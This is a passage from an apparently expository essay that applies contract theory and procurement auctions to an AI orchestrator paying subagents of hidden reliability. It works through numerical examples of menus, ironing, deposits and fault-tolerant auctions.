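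In Liu's example, output lies between 0 and 1/2. Producing an average output of α costs the less productive type α² and the more productive type (2/3)α³. If the two types are equally likely, the best single contract pays the agent about 39.5% of output and earns the principal 0.194. The best menu lets the agent choose between a target of 0.232 for a payment of 0.108 and a target of 0.421 for a payment of 0.149, with no payment if it falls short. The less productive type would have to spend 0.177 to be sure of reaching the larger target, so it takes the smaller one. The more productive type earns the same from either target and takes the larger. The menu earns the principal 0.198, about 2% more than the single contract.

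Liu also shows that such a menu beats a single contract exactly when a principal that knew the types would pay the less productive one at the steeper rate. This result assumes that riskier outputs are never cheaper to produce than steady ones, along with some regularity conditions. In the example, the two rates are 1/2 and 1/3. With only two possible outputs, a single contract is best again.

*Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) gives a complete test of whether a menu is incentive compatible in this kind of model. The hard part is ruling out an agent that takes another type's contract and then also departs from the effort meant for that type. The test therefore starts from what every type would do under every contract on the menu. For a type θ and a less productive type θ′, it adds up what each small rise in productivity between them is worth. That sum must be at least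 as large when every type in between takes its own contract as when they all take the contract of θ′.

Some of their best menus look easy to use. In one example, each type picks an output target and earns a bonus for reaching it. Another offers only two contracts, a flat wage and a bonus for the highest output, and the less productive types take the wage and produce the minimum. But these examples put no limit on penalties, so a vendor that missed its target might owe any amount. Even with unlimited penalties, types do not always separate. In one case, the principal would assign the types different efforts if it controlled effort directly, but because effort is hidden, it gives them all the same contract.

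An orchestrator could offer targets for work that comes in countable pieces, such as files converted or compiler warnings removed. A subagent can decide fairly precisely how many files to convert. It has much less control over whether it solves a hard problem, so the pass-or-fail model seems to fit hard problems better.

### Tasks of adjustable size

If the orchestrator can also vary how much work it buys, the quantity becomes part of the contract. Martimort and colleagues study a buyer that purchases q units from a seller whose cost per unit, θ, is private. The seller also chooses a hidden effort e, which is the probability of cutting a fixed cost by B. For instance, a vendor converting files might try to write a script that saves some of the setup work. The contract specifies a quantity, a base payment t (net of the fixed cost) and a bonus for cutting that cost.

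The seller's expected profit is

U(θ) = t − θq + R(e), with R(e) = eψ′(e) − ψ(e),

where ψ(e) is the cost of effort and R(e) is what the seller earns from the bonus beyond that cost. To keep sellers honest, U must fall at the rate q as θ rises, because a seller that overstates its unit cost by a cent saves a cent on each unit. Limited liability requires t ≥ θq, and therefore U(θ) ≥ R(e).

Without limited liability, quantity would do all the screening. Every seller would make the efficient effort, and the buyer would choose q so that

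S′(q) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

where S′(q) is the value of one more unit, F(θ) is the share of sellers with costs below θ and f(θ) is the density at θ. Buying less from high-cost sellers makes their contract less attractive to low-cost ones.

Limited liability ties the two instruments together. Low-cost sellers already earn a large information rent, which is enough to support the full bonus B and the efficient effort. High-cost sellers earn less, so the inequality U(θ) ≥ R(e) holds down their bonus and with it their effort. Buying more from a high-cost seller now has an extra benefit, because it raises the rents of all sellers with lower costs and so makes room for larger bonuses. The rule becomes

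S′(q) = θ + λ(θ)/f(θ),

where λ(θ) equals F(θ) minus the accumulated value of that extra effort. Since λ is zero at both ends of the cost range, even the highest-cost seller should produce its efficient quantity.

This is why the least efficient sellers often end up with the same quantity. Near the top of the cost range, quantity can rise with cost under the rule, but a menu that allowed this would lead low-cost sellers to claim high costs. The buyer therefore does best to hold quantity constant there. In one of Martimort and colleagues' numerical cases, unit costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the possible saving B is 1/2, and all sellers with costs above 0.52 produce the same amount. If B is 1 and everything else stays the same, every seller produces a different amount.

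Sellers with the same quantity still face different bonuses. But each expects the same profit from every bonus offered to the group, so their choices reveal their costs only if they break ties the way the buyer wants.

An orchestrator could copy this scheme for large batches of similar work. However, the hidden type in the model is the cost per unit, which does not affect the chance of success. The orchestrator would therefore find the vendor that converts files most cheaply, and would find the most reliable one only if it was also the cheapest.

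### Tasks that cost something to accept

When idling is free, every type is willing to accept any contract. A subagent that has to pay for inference even when it fails may refuse, and contracts that just cover each type's cost can then separate types on a pass-or-fail task. Gottlieb and Moreira derive conditions for this in their supplement. In the following example, which satisfies one set of those conditions, a success is worth 1.

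| | Low effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type A | Succeeds with probability 0.5, costs 0.25 | Succeeds with probability 0.9, costs 0.45 |
| Type B | Succeeds with probability 0.1, costs 0.12 | Succeeds with probability 0.3, costs 0.18 |

The orchestrator offers two contracts: a bonus of 0.5 alone, or a fixed payment of 0.075 with a bonus of 0.35. Type A takes the first and type B takes the second, and both make the high effort and break even. Neither gains by switching, since type A could at best break even on B's contract, by making the low effort, and type B would lose at least 0.03 on A's.

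The best single contract has a bonus of 0.5 and a fixed payment of 0.03. Type B would not accept without the fixed payment, which type A collects as a rent. If the types are equally likely, the menu earns 0.285, compared with 0.27 for the single contract.

The menu works only if nobody can collect the fixed payment for free. Even if a vendor's usual system has a high minimum cost, the vendor can write a few lines of code that accept the task and return an empty answer. The minimum cost holds only if something enforces it, such as the independent metering described above.

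Even an enforced minimum would leave the running example with a single contract. Gottlieb and Moreira prove that, on a pass-or-fail task where the principal wants every type to work, all types still get the same contract if one type meets three conditions, as the reliable type does here. That type has the highest cost of working, it needs the largest bonus to prefer working to slacking, and any other type has a lower critical value than it does if and only if that other type succeeds less often.

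### Subagents that dislike risk

The amount an orchestrator can save by steadying a risk-averse subagent's pay depends on how often the subagent succeeds. Suppose the subagent values money by its square root. A bonus b received with probability p is then worth the same to it as a guaranteed payment of p² × b. If the subagent succeeds nine times in ten, the orchestrator can replace an average payment of 0.9b with a guaranteed 0.81b, saving 10%. The saving rises to 70% for a subagent that succeeds three times in ten, because a guaranteed 0.09b replaces an average of 0.3b. The orchestrator therefore gains more by offering steady pay to the unreliable type, although it must keep some bonus if it wants that type to work.

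Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024) developed a method called decoupling for designing menus when both an agent's type and its effort are hidden. The principal first treats each type as known and works out the cheapest way to get a given effort from it while keeping it at a given level of satisfaction. The principal then uses those costs in an ordinary screening problem, as though it could control effort directly.

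The reduction is valid only under certain conditions, because it can miss a subagent that both lies about its type and slacks, as the reliable type did under the failed menu in the running example.

A menu does not always help, even when agents are risk-averse. Gottlieb and Moreira note that Castro-Pires and Moreira (2021) extended the single-contract result to risk-averse agents with limited liability whose cost of effort rises steeply enough. An orchestrator also cannot make a subagent risk-averse, because that depends on the subagent's vendor.

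### How hard menus are to find, and how much they can gain

An orchestrator that meets one of these conditions still has to work out which menu to offer. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that finding the best menu is APX-hard, and so is finding the best single contract, even when the subagent has only five possible actions. This means that for some fixed percentage, no efficient algorithm can always get within that percentage of the best profit, unless P = NP.

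Finding the best menu or the best single contract is computationally hard only when there are many types. If the number of types is fixed, an algorithm can find either one in polynomial time. The best single contract can also be found in polynomial time if the number of possible results is fixed, even with many types. For example, a pass-or-fail task has only two results, so the orchestrator only has to try the bonuses at which some type changes its effort, which are 0.1 and 0.3 in the running example.

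In 2020, Guruganesh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the best menu earned close to twice as much as the best single contract, but they left open whether that ratio could grow without limit. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can. In the table, "of order n" means within a constant factor of n.

| Comparison | Worst-case ratio | Assumptions |
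| --- | --- | --- |
| Best menu to best single contract | At least of order n | 3 types, n actions |
| Best menu to best single contract | At least of order log T | T types, 2 actions |
| Best randomized menu to best ordinary menu | At least of order T | T types, up to order T actions |
| Total possible gain to profit from the best linear contract | At most of order n log T | Types share the same costs and are equally likely |
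| Total possible gain to profit from the best linear contract | At most of order nT | Any costs and any odds |

The first two rows apply only to tasks with more than two possible results. On a pass-or-fail task, a menu gains nothing over a single contract (the ratio is exactly 1). Both rows describe cases built to favour menus, so an orchestrator should not expect gains of that size from an ordinary graded task.

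A randomized menu offers a choice of lotteries over contracts. The subagent picks a lottery, the orchestrator draws a contract from it and announces the result, and only then does the subagent choose its effort. Such menus can help even on a pass-or-fail task. Suppose that a success is worth 1 and that two types are equally likely. Type A succeeds one time in five at no cost, or always at a cost of 0.7. Type B can idle and fail, succeed one time in five at a cost of 0.1, or succeed three times in five at a cost of 0.4. No single bonus earns the orchestrator more than 0.1. It earns about 0.117 by offering these two lotteries:

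- a bonus of 0.875 with probability 1/3, and otherwise 0.5, which type A picks;
- a bonus of 0.75 with probability 5/6, and otherwise nothing, which type B picks.

The lotteries separate the types because a bonus of 0.5 is worth 0.1 to type A, which can succeed now and then for free, and nothing to type B. (Each type is in fact just indifferent between the two lotteries, so a tiny extra payment would have to settle the choice.)

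This example qualifies Gottlieb and Moreira's extension of their theorem to lotteries. Their proof treats an agent as responding to the average of its possible payments. That is correct if the lottery is drawn after the work, but a subagent that sees its bonus first can work hard for a large one and put in little effort for a small one. Lotteries still wouldn't help in the running example. They could cut the cheap type's rent only by sometimes offering the reliable type a bonus too small to be worth working for, and the lost work is worth more than the rent saved.

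Randomized menus have practical advantages for software. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that the best randomized menus can be computed efficiently, unlike the best ordinary menus. An orchestrator could also draw from a public source of random numbers that the subagent can check. But it would have to honour every draw. When the lotteries are over linear contracts, which pay the subagent a fixed share of the result's value, the best menu sometimes includes a share above 100%. If that share is drawn, the orchestrator loses money whenever the subagent succeeds.

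A non-randomized menu of linear contracts is no better than a single one, because every subagent picks the highest share. A single linear contract is easy to compute, and the last two rows of the table show limits on how badly it can perform, whatever the number of possible results. If each type can only work or do nothing, and doing nothing earns the orchestrator nothing, even the best randomized menu of linear contracts earns the orchestrator at most a constant multiple of what the best single linear contract earns.

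## Several subagents competing for one task

The menus described so far vary only what the orchestrator pays. When several subagents want the same task, the orchestrator can also choose who gets it. A subagent that asks for a larger bonus may then lose the task to a rival, so it has a reason not to overstate what it needs. But this competition sorts subagents by their critical value c/p, the smallest bonus at which they would work, and the subagent with the lowest critical value may be unreliable.

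### Auctions for contracts

Economists began combining auctions with incentive contracts in the 1980s. *Bidding for Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1986) studies government contracts for which firms submit sealed bids and the winner's effort is hidden. The bids reveal the firms' relative expected costs. The best linear contract has to encourage the winner to limit costs, stimulate bidding, and share risk, and it never simply reimburses whatever the winner spends.

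A year later, McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, found that a more capable agent should keep a larger share of what its extra work produces. Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, studied the auction of a project whose winner can invest in cutting its costs. In one version of their optimal auction, each firm has a bid that is best for it whatever its rivals do, and the winner gets a linear incentive contract with terms that depend on the top two bids.

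In these papers, the auction limits the winner's profit and the contract motivates its effort, and neither interferes with the other. *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* (Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree, 2021) points out that the two 1987 models assume that firms are risk-neutral and have unlimited liability, and that the buyer can deduce a firm's effort once it knows the firm's type. Under these assumptions, high-cost firms have no incentive to pose as low-cost ones, and another bidder can only help the buyer. The assumptions about liability and effort do not fit an orchestrator that cannot see a subagent's effort or charge it for failing.

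### A model with limited liability

Bollini and colleagues keep the auction approach but assume limited liability and a pass-or-fail task. Their model is the one behind the running example, with N subagents competing for the task. Each has one of K possible types, and one subagent's type carries no information about another's. Events run in this order:

1. The orchestrator commits to an allocation rule and a payment rule. For every combination of reports, the first gives each subagent's chance of getting the task and the second gives the bonus for success.
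2. Each subagent reports a type, which may be false.
3. The orchestrator awards the task to one subagent, or to nobody, and announces the bonus.
4. The winner decides whether to work.
5. The winner receives the bonus if the task passes the check. A winner that fails receives nothing, and neither do the losers.

As with a menu, the rules must satisfy participation and incentive compatibility. A subagent can now lie, wait to see the bonus, and then work only if the bonus is large enough, so the rules must also deter this strategy.

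### Why only the critical value matters

For any report, let x be the chance that it wins the task, averaged over what the rivals might report. Let β be the average bonus that comes with it, counting zero whenever the task goes elsewhere. A subagent that makes this report and works whenever it wins expects to earn

p × β − c × x = p × (β − v × x), where v = c/p.

The factor p in front is the same whatever the subagent reports, so the subagent prefers the report with the highest β − v × x. Its success probability and cost therefore affect its choice only through their ratio, the critical value v.

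The orchestrator's profit still depends on p, since an award with bonus b earns it p × (1 − b). A subagent that succeeds one time in ten at a cost of 0.03 has a critical value of 0.3, the same as the reliable type in the running example, which succeeds nine times in ten. So both rank all reports in the same order. The rules can favour the more reliable one only if both are indifferent between two reports and each chooses the honest one.

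When critical values differ, the type with the lower one must get the task at least as often. Take two types with critical values v < v′, and write (x, β) and (x′, β′) for what their honest reports bring. Neither gains by copying the other's report, so

β − v × x ≥ β′ − v × x′

β′ − v′ × x′ ≥ β − v′ × x

Adding the two lines and cancelling β and β′ leaves (v′ − v) × (x − x′) ≥ 0, and therefore x ≥ x′.

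The proof considers only liars that always work. Allowing them to idle would make lying more attractive, so it could not relax the requirement.

### How the orchestrator picks a winner

The converse also holds. If lower critical values never win less often, some set of bonuses keeps every subagent honest. To find the cheapest such set, list a subagent's possible types in order of critical value. The last type on the list receives exactly its critical value. Each earlier type receives just enough to stop it from reporting the next type along:

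β(k) = β(k + 1) + (x(k) − x(k + 1)) × v(k).

Once the bonuses follow from the allocation rule, Bollini and colleagues can write the profit in terms of the allocation alone, as Roger Myerson did for ordinary auctions in 1981. Each type gets a score, its virtual utility:

φ(k) = p(k) × (1 − v(k)) − (v(k) − v(k − 1)) × R(k) / μ(k).

Here μ(k) is the chance of meeting type k, and R(k) is the sum of μ × p over all types earlier on the list. The first term is what the orchestrator would earn from type k if it paid only the critical value. The second is the cost of paying more to every type with a lower critical value, because each has more to gain by posing as type k when type k wins more often. This term is zero for the first type on the list. The average profit equals the average score of the winner.

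Suppose the reliable type in the running example cost only 0.045 to run instead of 0.27. Its critical value would be 0.05, below the cheap type's 0.1. It would score 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the cheap type would score 0.27 − 0.05 × 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.24. The scores fall as the critical value rises, so the orchestrator can give the task to the subagent with the highest score. If two subagents compete and the first wins ties, the outcomes are:

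| Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Chance | Winner | Bonus | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.16 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.855 |
| Reliable | Cheap | 0.24 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.810 |
| Cheap | Reliable | 0.24 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.855 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 0.36 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.270 |

The bonus in each row is the highest critical value that the winner could have reported and still won. A subagent's report therefore affects whether it wins but not what it receives, so it can't gain by lying, whatever its rival reports. Bollini and colleagues prove that such bonuses always earn as much as the best ones that depend on the winner's own report.

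The orchestrator's average profit is 0.634, compared with 0.486 from a single subagent and 0.644 with full information about both. In this case competition finds the reliable subagent whenever there is one, and the orchestrator loses only 0.01 relative to full information. This result depends on the two types being independent, but two vendors that build on the same underlying model may be good or bad together. If they always had the same type, the same rules would earn only 0.504.

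### When the cheap type comes first

With the original numbers, the cheap type has the lower critical value and comes first on the list. It scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the reliable type scores 0.63 − 0.2 × 0.18 / 0.4 = 0.54. The orchestrator would like to hire the reliable type more often because it scores higher, but incentive compatibility does not allow the reliable type to be hired more often than the cheap one.

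The best the orchestrator can do is hire both types equally often, treating them as one type with the weighted average score, 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.378. This is called ironing. With longer lists, the orchestrator merges neighbouring types whose scores rise when they should fall, gives the group its weighted average, and repeats until no score is higher than the one before it. The task then goes to the subagent with the highest ironed score. A fixed rule settles ties, and if no score is positive, nobody gets the task.

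An orchestrator can compute all this quickly, even with many subagents, because it handles each subagent's list separately. This is unusual, because finding the best contract for even one subagent can be hard when there are more effort levels and results.

In the running example, every subagent has an ironed score of 0.378 whichever type it reports. The orchestrator may as well choose one in advance and offer it a bonus of 0.3, as it would with a single subagent. It therefore gains nothing from additional candidates with the same odds.

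An ordinary auction would do worse. In such an auction, the orchestrator asks each subagent for the smallest bonus it would work for, awards the task to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. Subagents bid their true critical values, and a cheap subagent wins whenever at least one takes part.

| Number of subagents | Ordinary auction | Best mechanism | Full information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
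| 1 | – | 0.378 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.378 | 0.628 |

With more bidders, full information becomes more valuable because the group is more likely to include a reliable subagent. The auction also becomes less profitable, since a cheap subagent is more likely to be bidding.

Public buyers face the same problem when suppliers' low bids reflect poor quality, and many reject abnormally low bids. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, propose a lowball lottery auction, which has a floor price as well as a reserve price. Under some conditions it is the best mechanism for the buyer, for society, or for any weighting of the two. The floor works much like ironing because it stops suppliers from winning by bidding ever lower. In the running example, if the orchestrator accepted no bid below 0.3, all the subagents would bid the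 same amount and it would have to choose by lot, which would restore the profit of 0.378.

*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) reaches a related answer for a broader class of purchases. Under mild conditions, the buyer does best with a bid-restricted auction, where each seller has a bid that is best whatever the others do, as in a second-price auction. The paper also describes earlier work in which the buyer sometimes does better to skip the auction and make take-it-or-leave-it offers to one seller after another. Zhang's examples are goods such as custom software, whose true quality may emerge only long after the buyer signs the contract. An orchestrator that pays only for passed checks is better protected than such a buyer, but an auction still steers it towards the cheap type.

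Which of the two cases applies depends on why some subagents are more reliable than others. If a vendor has a better model that costs no more to run, its higher p lowers c/p, and competition favours it. If a vendor gets its reliability by spending more on computation, competition favours it only if its success rate rises by a larger proportion than its spending. In the running example, the reliable type spends nine times as much as the cheap type but succeeds only three times as often, so its c/p is three times as high. When extra computation brings diminishing returns like these, competing on the bonus favours the vendors that spend less.

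### A known alternative

The orchestrator often has a fallback whose record it knows, such as a model run by its own operator. Suppose the fallback succeeds with probability 0.8 at a cost of 0.4. Its critical value is then 0.5, and the orchestrator earns 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 by using it. The other candidate is a single subagent of unknown type from the running example.

With full information, the orchestrator would hire the unknown subagent if it was reliable, for a profit of 0.63, and use the alternative otherwise. Its expected profit would be 0.4 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.492.

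It cannot do this when the type is hidden. Any bonus large enough to make the reliable type work is at least 0.3, and at that bonus a cheap subagent earns at least 0.06 by claiming to be reliable. If the report "cheap" leads to rejection, no cheap subagent will make it. The orchestrator has to choose among the following:

| Policy | Profit |
| --- | --- |
| Hire the unknown subagent whatever its type | 0.378 |
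| Hire it only if it is cheap | 0.322 |
| Always use the alternative | 0.400 |
| Hire it only if it is reliable (needs full information) | 0.492 |

Awarding the task by lot would not help. Let x be the cheap type's chance of getting the task and x′ the reliable type's. Using the scores 0.27 and 0.54, the profit is

0.4 + 0.6 × x × (0.27 − 0.4) + 0.4 × x′ × (0.54 − 0.4) = 0.4 − 0.078x + 0.056x′.

Since x must be at least x′, the best choice is to set both to zero. The orchestrator hires neither type and earns 0.4. It passes over a subagent that has a 40% chance of being the best available, and earns 0.092 less per task than it would with full information.

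The ordering applies only to the possible types of one subagent. Here the alternative has the highest critical value and still gets the task, because the orchestrator knows which candidate is which, so the unknown subagent cannot pose as the alternative. The ordering also doesn't restrict how the orchestrator uses other public information about a subagent. If the unknown subagent came from a vendor whose products were reliable more than about 45% of the time, instead of 40%, the orchestrator would do better hiring it at a bonus of 0.3 than using the alternative.

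The ordering also depends on paying only for success. Bollini and colleagues rule out payments to subagents that do not get the task. Without that rule, the orchestrator could pay 0.09 to a subagent that reports being cheap and steps aside, and offer a bonus of 0.4 to one that reports being reliable. Each type would earn 0.09 from either report, so neither would gain by lying. The orchestrator would hire the reliable type, use the alternative in place of the cheap one, and earn 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.402, which is barely more than 0.4. In an open market, the 0.09 payment for stepping aside would also attract subagents registered only to collect it.

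### How much profit hidden types can cost

Bollini and colleagues prove that the best mechanism always earns at least 1/(NK) of the full-information profit, where N is the number of subagents and K is the number of types each might have. A simple rule guarantees this. For every subagent and each of its possible types, the orchestrator computes μ × p × (1 − v), where μ is the probability of that type and p × (1 − v) is the profit it would bring at its critical value. The orchestrator finds the subagent and type with the largest product, offers the task to that subagent alone, and sets the bonus at that type's critical value.

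Under this rule, the orchestrator earns at least the number picked, because the chosen type works at that bonus, and any type with a lower critical value that also works only adds to the profit. With full information, the orchestrator could earn at most the sum of all NK numbers. None of them is larger than the one picked, so under the rule it earns at least 1/(NK) of that sum.

In the example with a known alternative, the numbers are 0.252 for the reliable type, 0.162 for the cheap type and 0.4 for the alternative. The rule picks the alternative, which is also the best choice overall, and earns 81% of the full-information profit.

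The guarantee cannot improve by more than a constant factor, because Bollini and colleagues construct cases in which the best mechanism earns at most 8/(NK) of the full-information profit. In their construction with ten subagents and five types, each subagent has a 95% chance of being nearly useless, costing nothing to run and succeeding about once in 285 tasks. Otherwise it always succeeds, at a cost of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 or 0.9375, with the more expensive types being more common. An orchestrator with full information would look for a capable subagent among the ten and earn at least 0.042. The best mechanism earns at most 0.0035, about a twelfth of that. The nearly useless type has a critical value of zero, so the orchestrator can never hire a subagent more often when it is capable than when it is nearly useless.

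The numbers in this construction are extreme, and even with full information the principal earns very little. But it is easy to imagine a market where a few capable, expensive subagents are hard to tell apart from many that cost almost nothing to run, since anyone can put a small model behind an interface and call it an expert.

### Subagents that can pass without working

In the model so far, an idle subagent always fails. If it sometimes passes by luck, adding competitors can reduce the orchestrator's profit even when the best subagents have the lowest costs. Chakraborty and colleagues model firms with either a low or a high cost of effort. Both types succeed equally often if they work, and an idle firm also succeeds some of the time. The buyer wants whichever firm wins to work hard, and without competition the buyer could not screen the firms at all.

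Competition lowers the profit that a low-cost firm can make by overstating its cost. But it also tempts high-cost firms to claim a low cost, win the contract and then idle, hoping to succeed by luck. Suppose each firm has a 0.4 chance of having low costs, and the contract goes to a random firm among those that report low costs, or among all firms if none do. With one rival, a high-cost firm wins 30% of the time if it is honest and 80% if it lies. With four rivals, it wins about 2.6% of the time if it is honest and 46% if it lies. Because an honest high-cost firm wins so rarely, the buyer has to promise it a large profit when it does win to keep it from lying.

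When this effect is strong enough, a buyer that must always choose a low-cost firm if there is one does best to limit the number of bidders. A buyer without that constraint can get the same result by sometimes giving the contract to a high-cost firm at random, and extra bidders then neither help nor hurt. Chakraborty and colleagues find some evidence of both practices. The European Commission recommends inviting only some of the potential suppliers when competition is strong, and California's transport department did not choose the lowest bidder in nearly 4% of its auctions. They also cite a study estimating that a Korean rule, which discards the lowest bids using a partly random cutoff, lowers social cost by 7% compared with a standard auction.

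The size of this problem depends on how often the orchestrator's check accepts an answer from a subagent that did no work. Lean, the proof checker, will almost never accept such a proof, so the number of bidders matters little there. Guesses often pass on multiple-choice questions, so an orchestrator should be wary of opening the bidding to everyone for those tasks.

### Several tasks at once

An orchestrator that splits up a job usually has several tasks to assign. Bollini and colleagues extend their model to M tasks, where each subagent can take at most one and may have a different p and c for each. A type now has one critical value per task. A subagent might have the lowest critical value for fixing bugs and the highest for writing documentation, so its possible types can no longer be ranked in a single order, which the scores and the ironing require.

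A best mechanism may not even exist. Bollini and colleagues show this with two subagents, two tasks worth 1 each, and two possible types:

| Type | Chance | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | 0.99 | Succeeds with probability 1, costs 0.25 | Cannot do it |
| Generalist | 0.01 | Succeeds with probability 0.1, costs 0.01 | Succeeds with probability 0.1, costs 0.2 |

Task 2 is not worth doing, since a generalist would spend 0.2 on a 10% chance of producing 1. If the orchestrator ignores task 2, it earns at most 0.743, by giving task 1 to a fixed subagent at a bonus of 0.25. The orchestrator would rather avoid generalists, but a generalist that poses as a specialist earns 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015 whenever it gets task 1.

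Task 2 gives the orchestrator a way to pay generalists for their honesty. It promises any subagent that reports being a generalist a small chance ε of receiving task 2 with a very large bonus L. To match the 0.015 that lying would bring, it sets

ε × (0.1 × L − 0.2) = 0.015, which gives L = 2 + 0.15/ε.

The bonus is 17 if ε is one in a hundred and 152 if ε is one in a thousand. A specialist has no reason to take the offer, because it cannot do task 2 and so can never collect the bonus. In the example with a known alternative, by contrast, any subagent could have claimed the nine cents for stepping aside.

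The orchestrator still loses profit whenever a generalist attempts task 2, because the attempt costs more than it is worth. It can always reduce this loss further by awarding the task less often and making the bonus larger, but if it never awards the task, generalists have no reason to be honest. Profit can therefore approach a limit of at least 0.7498, close to the full-information profit of 0.7499, though no mechanism reaches it.

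Bollini and colleagues show how to get within any chosen percentage of the limit. They prove that some mechanism with bonuses below a known cap comes that close. With this cap, finding the best mechanism becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Its variables include the probability of every assignment of tasks after every combination of reports, so the program grows rapidly with the number of subagents. With five tasks and four types per subagent, there are 8,704 of these probabilities for three subagents and about 67 billion for ten. The method is therefore efficient only for a small, fixed number of subagents.

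Randomizing the bonuses themselves would not raise the profit, with one task or several. An honest subagent cares only about its average bonus, but a liar can work when the bonus is high and idle when it is low, so random bonuses would only make lying more attractive. The random menus that helped in the previous section relied on subagents having more than two levels of effort.

On one-dollar tasks, the two-task scheme requires the orchestrator to promise $152 for work worth a dollar, once in every thousand honest reports from a generalist. Subagents would have to trust both the draw and the orchestrator's ability to pay, and the scheme raises profit by less than 1%. An orchestrator with a firm limit on what it can pay avoids the problem, because a best mechanism exists for any fixed cap on the bonus.

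## Deposits and penalties for failure

A bonus alone did not let the orchestrator hire only reliable subagents when it couldn't tell the types apart, because a failed task costs the cheap type only its three cents of computation. A deposit makes failure more expensive. The subagent puts up money in advance, gets it back along with a payment if the task passes the check, and loses it if the task fails. The cheap type fails seven times in ten and the reliable type once in ten, so the same deposit costs the cheap type seven times as much on average.

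### A nine-cent deposit

Take the example with the known alternative, which earns the orchestrator 0.4. At a bonus of 0.3, the reliable type breaks even and the cheap type earns 0.06. Now add a deposit of 0.09. The reliable type loses 0.009 of it on average, and the orchestrator makes up for this by raising the success payment to 0.31. The cheap type loses 0.063 on average and recovers only 0.003 from the higher payment, so its profit disappears:

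Reliable: 0.9 × 0.31 − 0.1 × 0.09 − 0.27 = 0

Cheap: 0.3 × 0.31 − 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.03 = 0

The cheap type gains nothing by accepting. To break the tie, the orchestrator can ask for a slightly larger deposit. With a deposit of 0.18 and a payment of 0.32, the cheap type would lose 0.06 per task. The orchestrator earns 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.63 when the subagent is reliable, and uses the alternative, which earns 0.4, when it is not. Its average profit is 0.4 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.492, which equals the full-information profit. The orchestrator also learns whether the subagent is reliable, since only a reliable one accepts.

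With a deposit D and a success payment b, a subagent that works expects to earn

p × (b + D) − D − c.

The critical value c/p therefore no longer determines whether a subagent gains from a contract. A subagent that succeeds one time in ten at a cost of 0.03 has the same critical value as the reliable type, but it would lose 0.08 on the nine-cent contract.

Deposits also make it worthwhile to offer a menu of contracts. Suppose there is no alternative and the orchestrator wants to hire both types. It can offer a choice between the nine-cent contract and a plain bonus of 0.1. Each type breaks even on the contract meant for it and gains nothing by switching, so the orchestrator earns 0.414, compared with 0.378 from the best single bonus. Only limited liability had prevented this gain.

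The smallest deposit that works is the cheap type's profit without a deposit, divided by 1 minus the ratio of the two success probabilities. Here that is 0.06 / (1 − 0.3/0.9) = 0.09. The closer the two types are in reliability, the larger the deposit has to be for a given profit. If they are equally reliable, no deposit can separate them, but the orchestrator would then prefer the one with lower costs anyway. A subagent that does no work and passes one time in four by luck would still make 0.01 with a deposit of 0.09, so keeping it out takes a slightly larger deposit of just over 0.10.

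With three types, a deposit may not recover everything. Suppose a middle type succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.18, which makes it slightly better than the alternative. A contract's average payment rises linearly with p, so the middle type receives an amount halfway between what the cheap and reliable types would receive from the same contract. For the middle type to break even, the other two must receive 0.18 on average. Their costs average only 0.15, so at least one of them profits from the middle type's contract. With a deposit of 0.12 and a payment of 0.38, for instance, the cheap type breaks even but the reliable type earns a profit of 0.06.

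### Auctions that pay by result

The orchestrator must know each type's cost and success rate to set the nine-cent contract. An auction can work without this information. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) studies a buyer that assigns tasks to agents whose costs and chances of success are both private. If the buyer picks the agent that claims the highest chance of success and pays a fixed sum for a success, every agent claims to be certain of succeeding. The paper's 2002 conference version, *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, notes that when attempts cost nothing, agents make the same claim under any rule that never makes them pay.

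Their solution gives each agent a score, V × p − c, where V is the value of a success and p and c are the agent's reported probability of success and cost. The agent with the highest score wins the task and pays the runner-up's score, H, whether or not it succeeds. It receives V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so in effect it buys the task for H and keeps the value of the result.

In their example, V is 210. One agent succeeds half the time at a cost of 30, a second always succeeds at a cost of 100, and a third succeeds nine times in ten at a cost of 60. The scores are 75, 110 and 129. The third agent wins, receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. On average it earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19, the gap between its score and the runner-up's. The buyer ends up with 110 whether the agent succeeds or fails.

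Porter and colleagues assume that the winner always tries, but they say their results also hold if it can choose not to, because an agent that keeps the full value of a success has every reason to try. The rule therefore deals with hidden effort as well as hidden ability.

Orchestrators often need several pieces of work that are useless separately, such as a new feature and the database change it depends on, and an auction for them can make the buyer pay more than the work is worth. Suppose two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing apart. Each of two agents can do one of them without fail, at a cost of either 0 or 2. An agent whose cost is 2 must be paid at least 2, and so must an agent whose cost is 0, because it could claim that its cost is 2. If both costs are 0, the buyer pays at least 4 for work worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism avoids this while always picking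 the best agents, keeping them honest and leaving none of them with an expected loss. When one task can start only after another has succeeded, honesty is sure to be an agent's best choice only if the other agents are honest too.

They had no solution for the fines. In another of their examples, a contractor receives 170 for a success and pays 130 for a failure, earning 10 on average. A buyer that can verify costs after the work is done can make the payments much smaller and keep nearly all the surplus, but an outside vendor's costs are usually hard to verify.

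### The Error-Aware Reverse Auction

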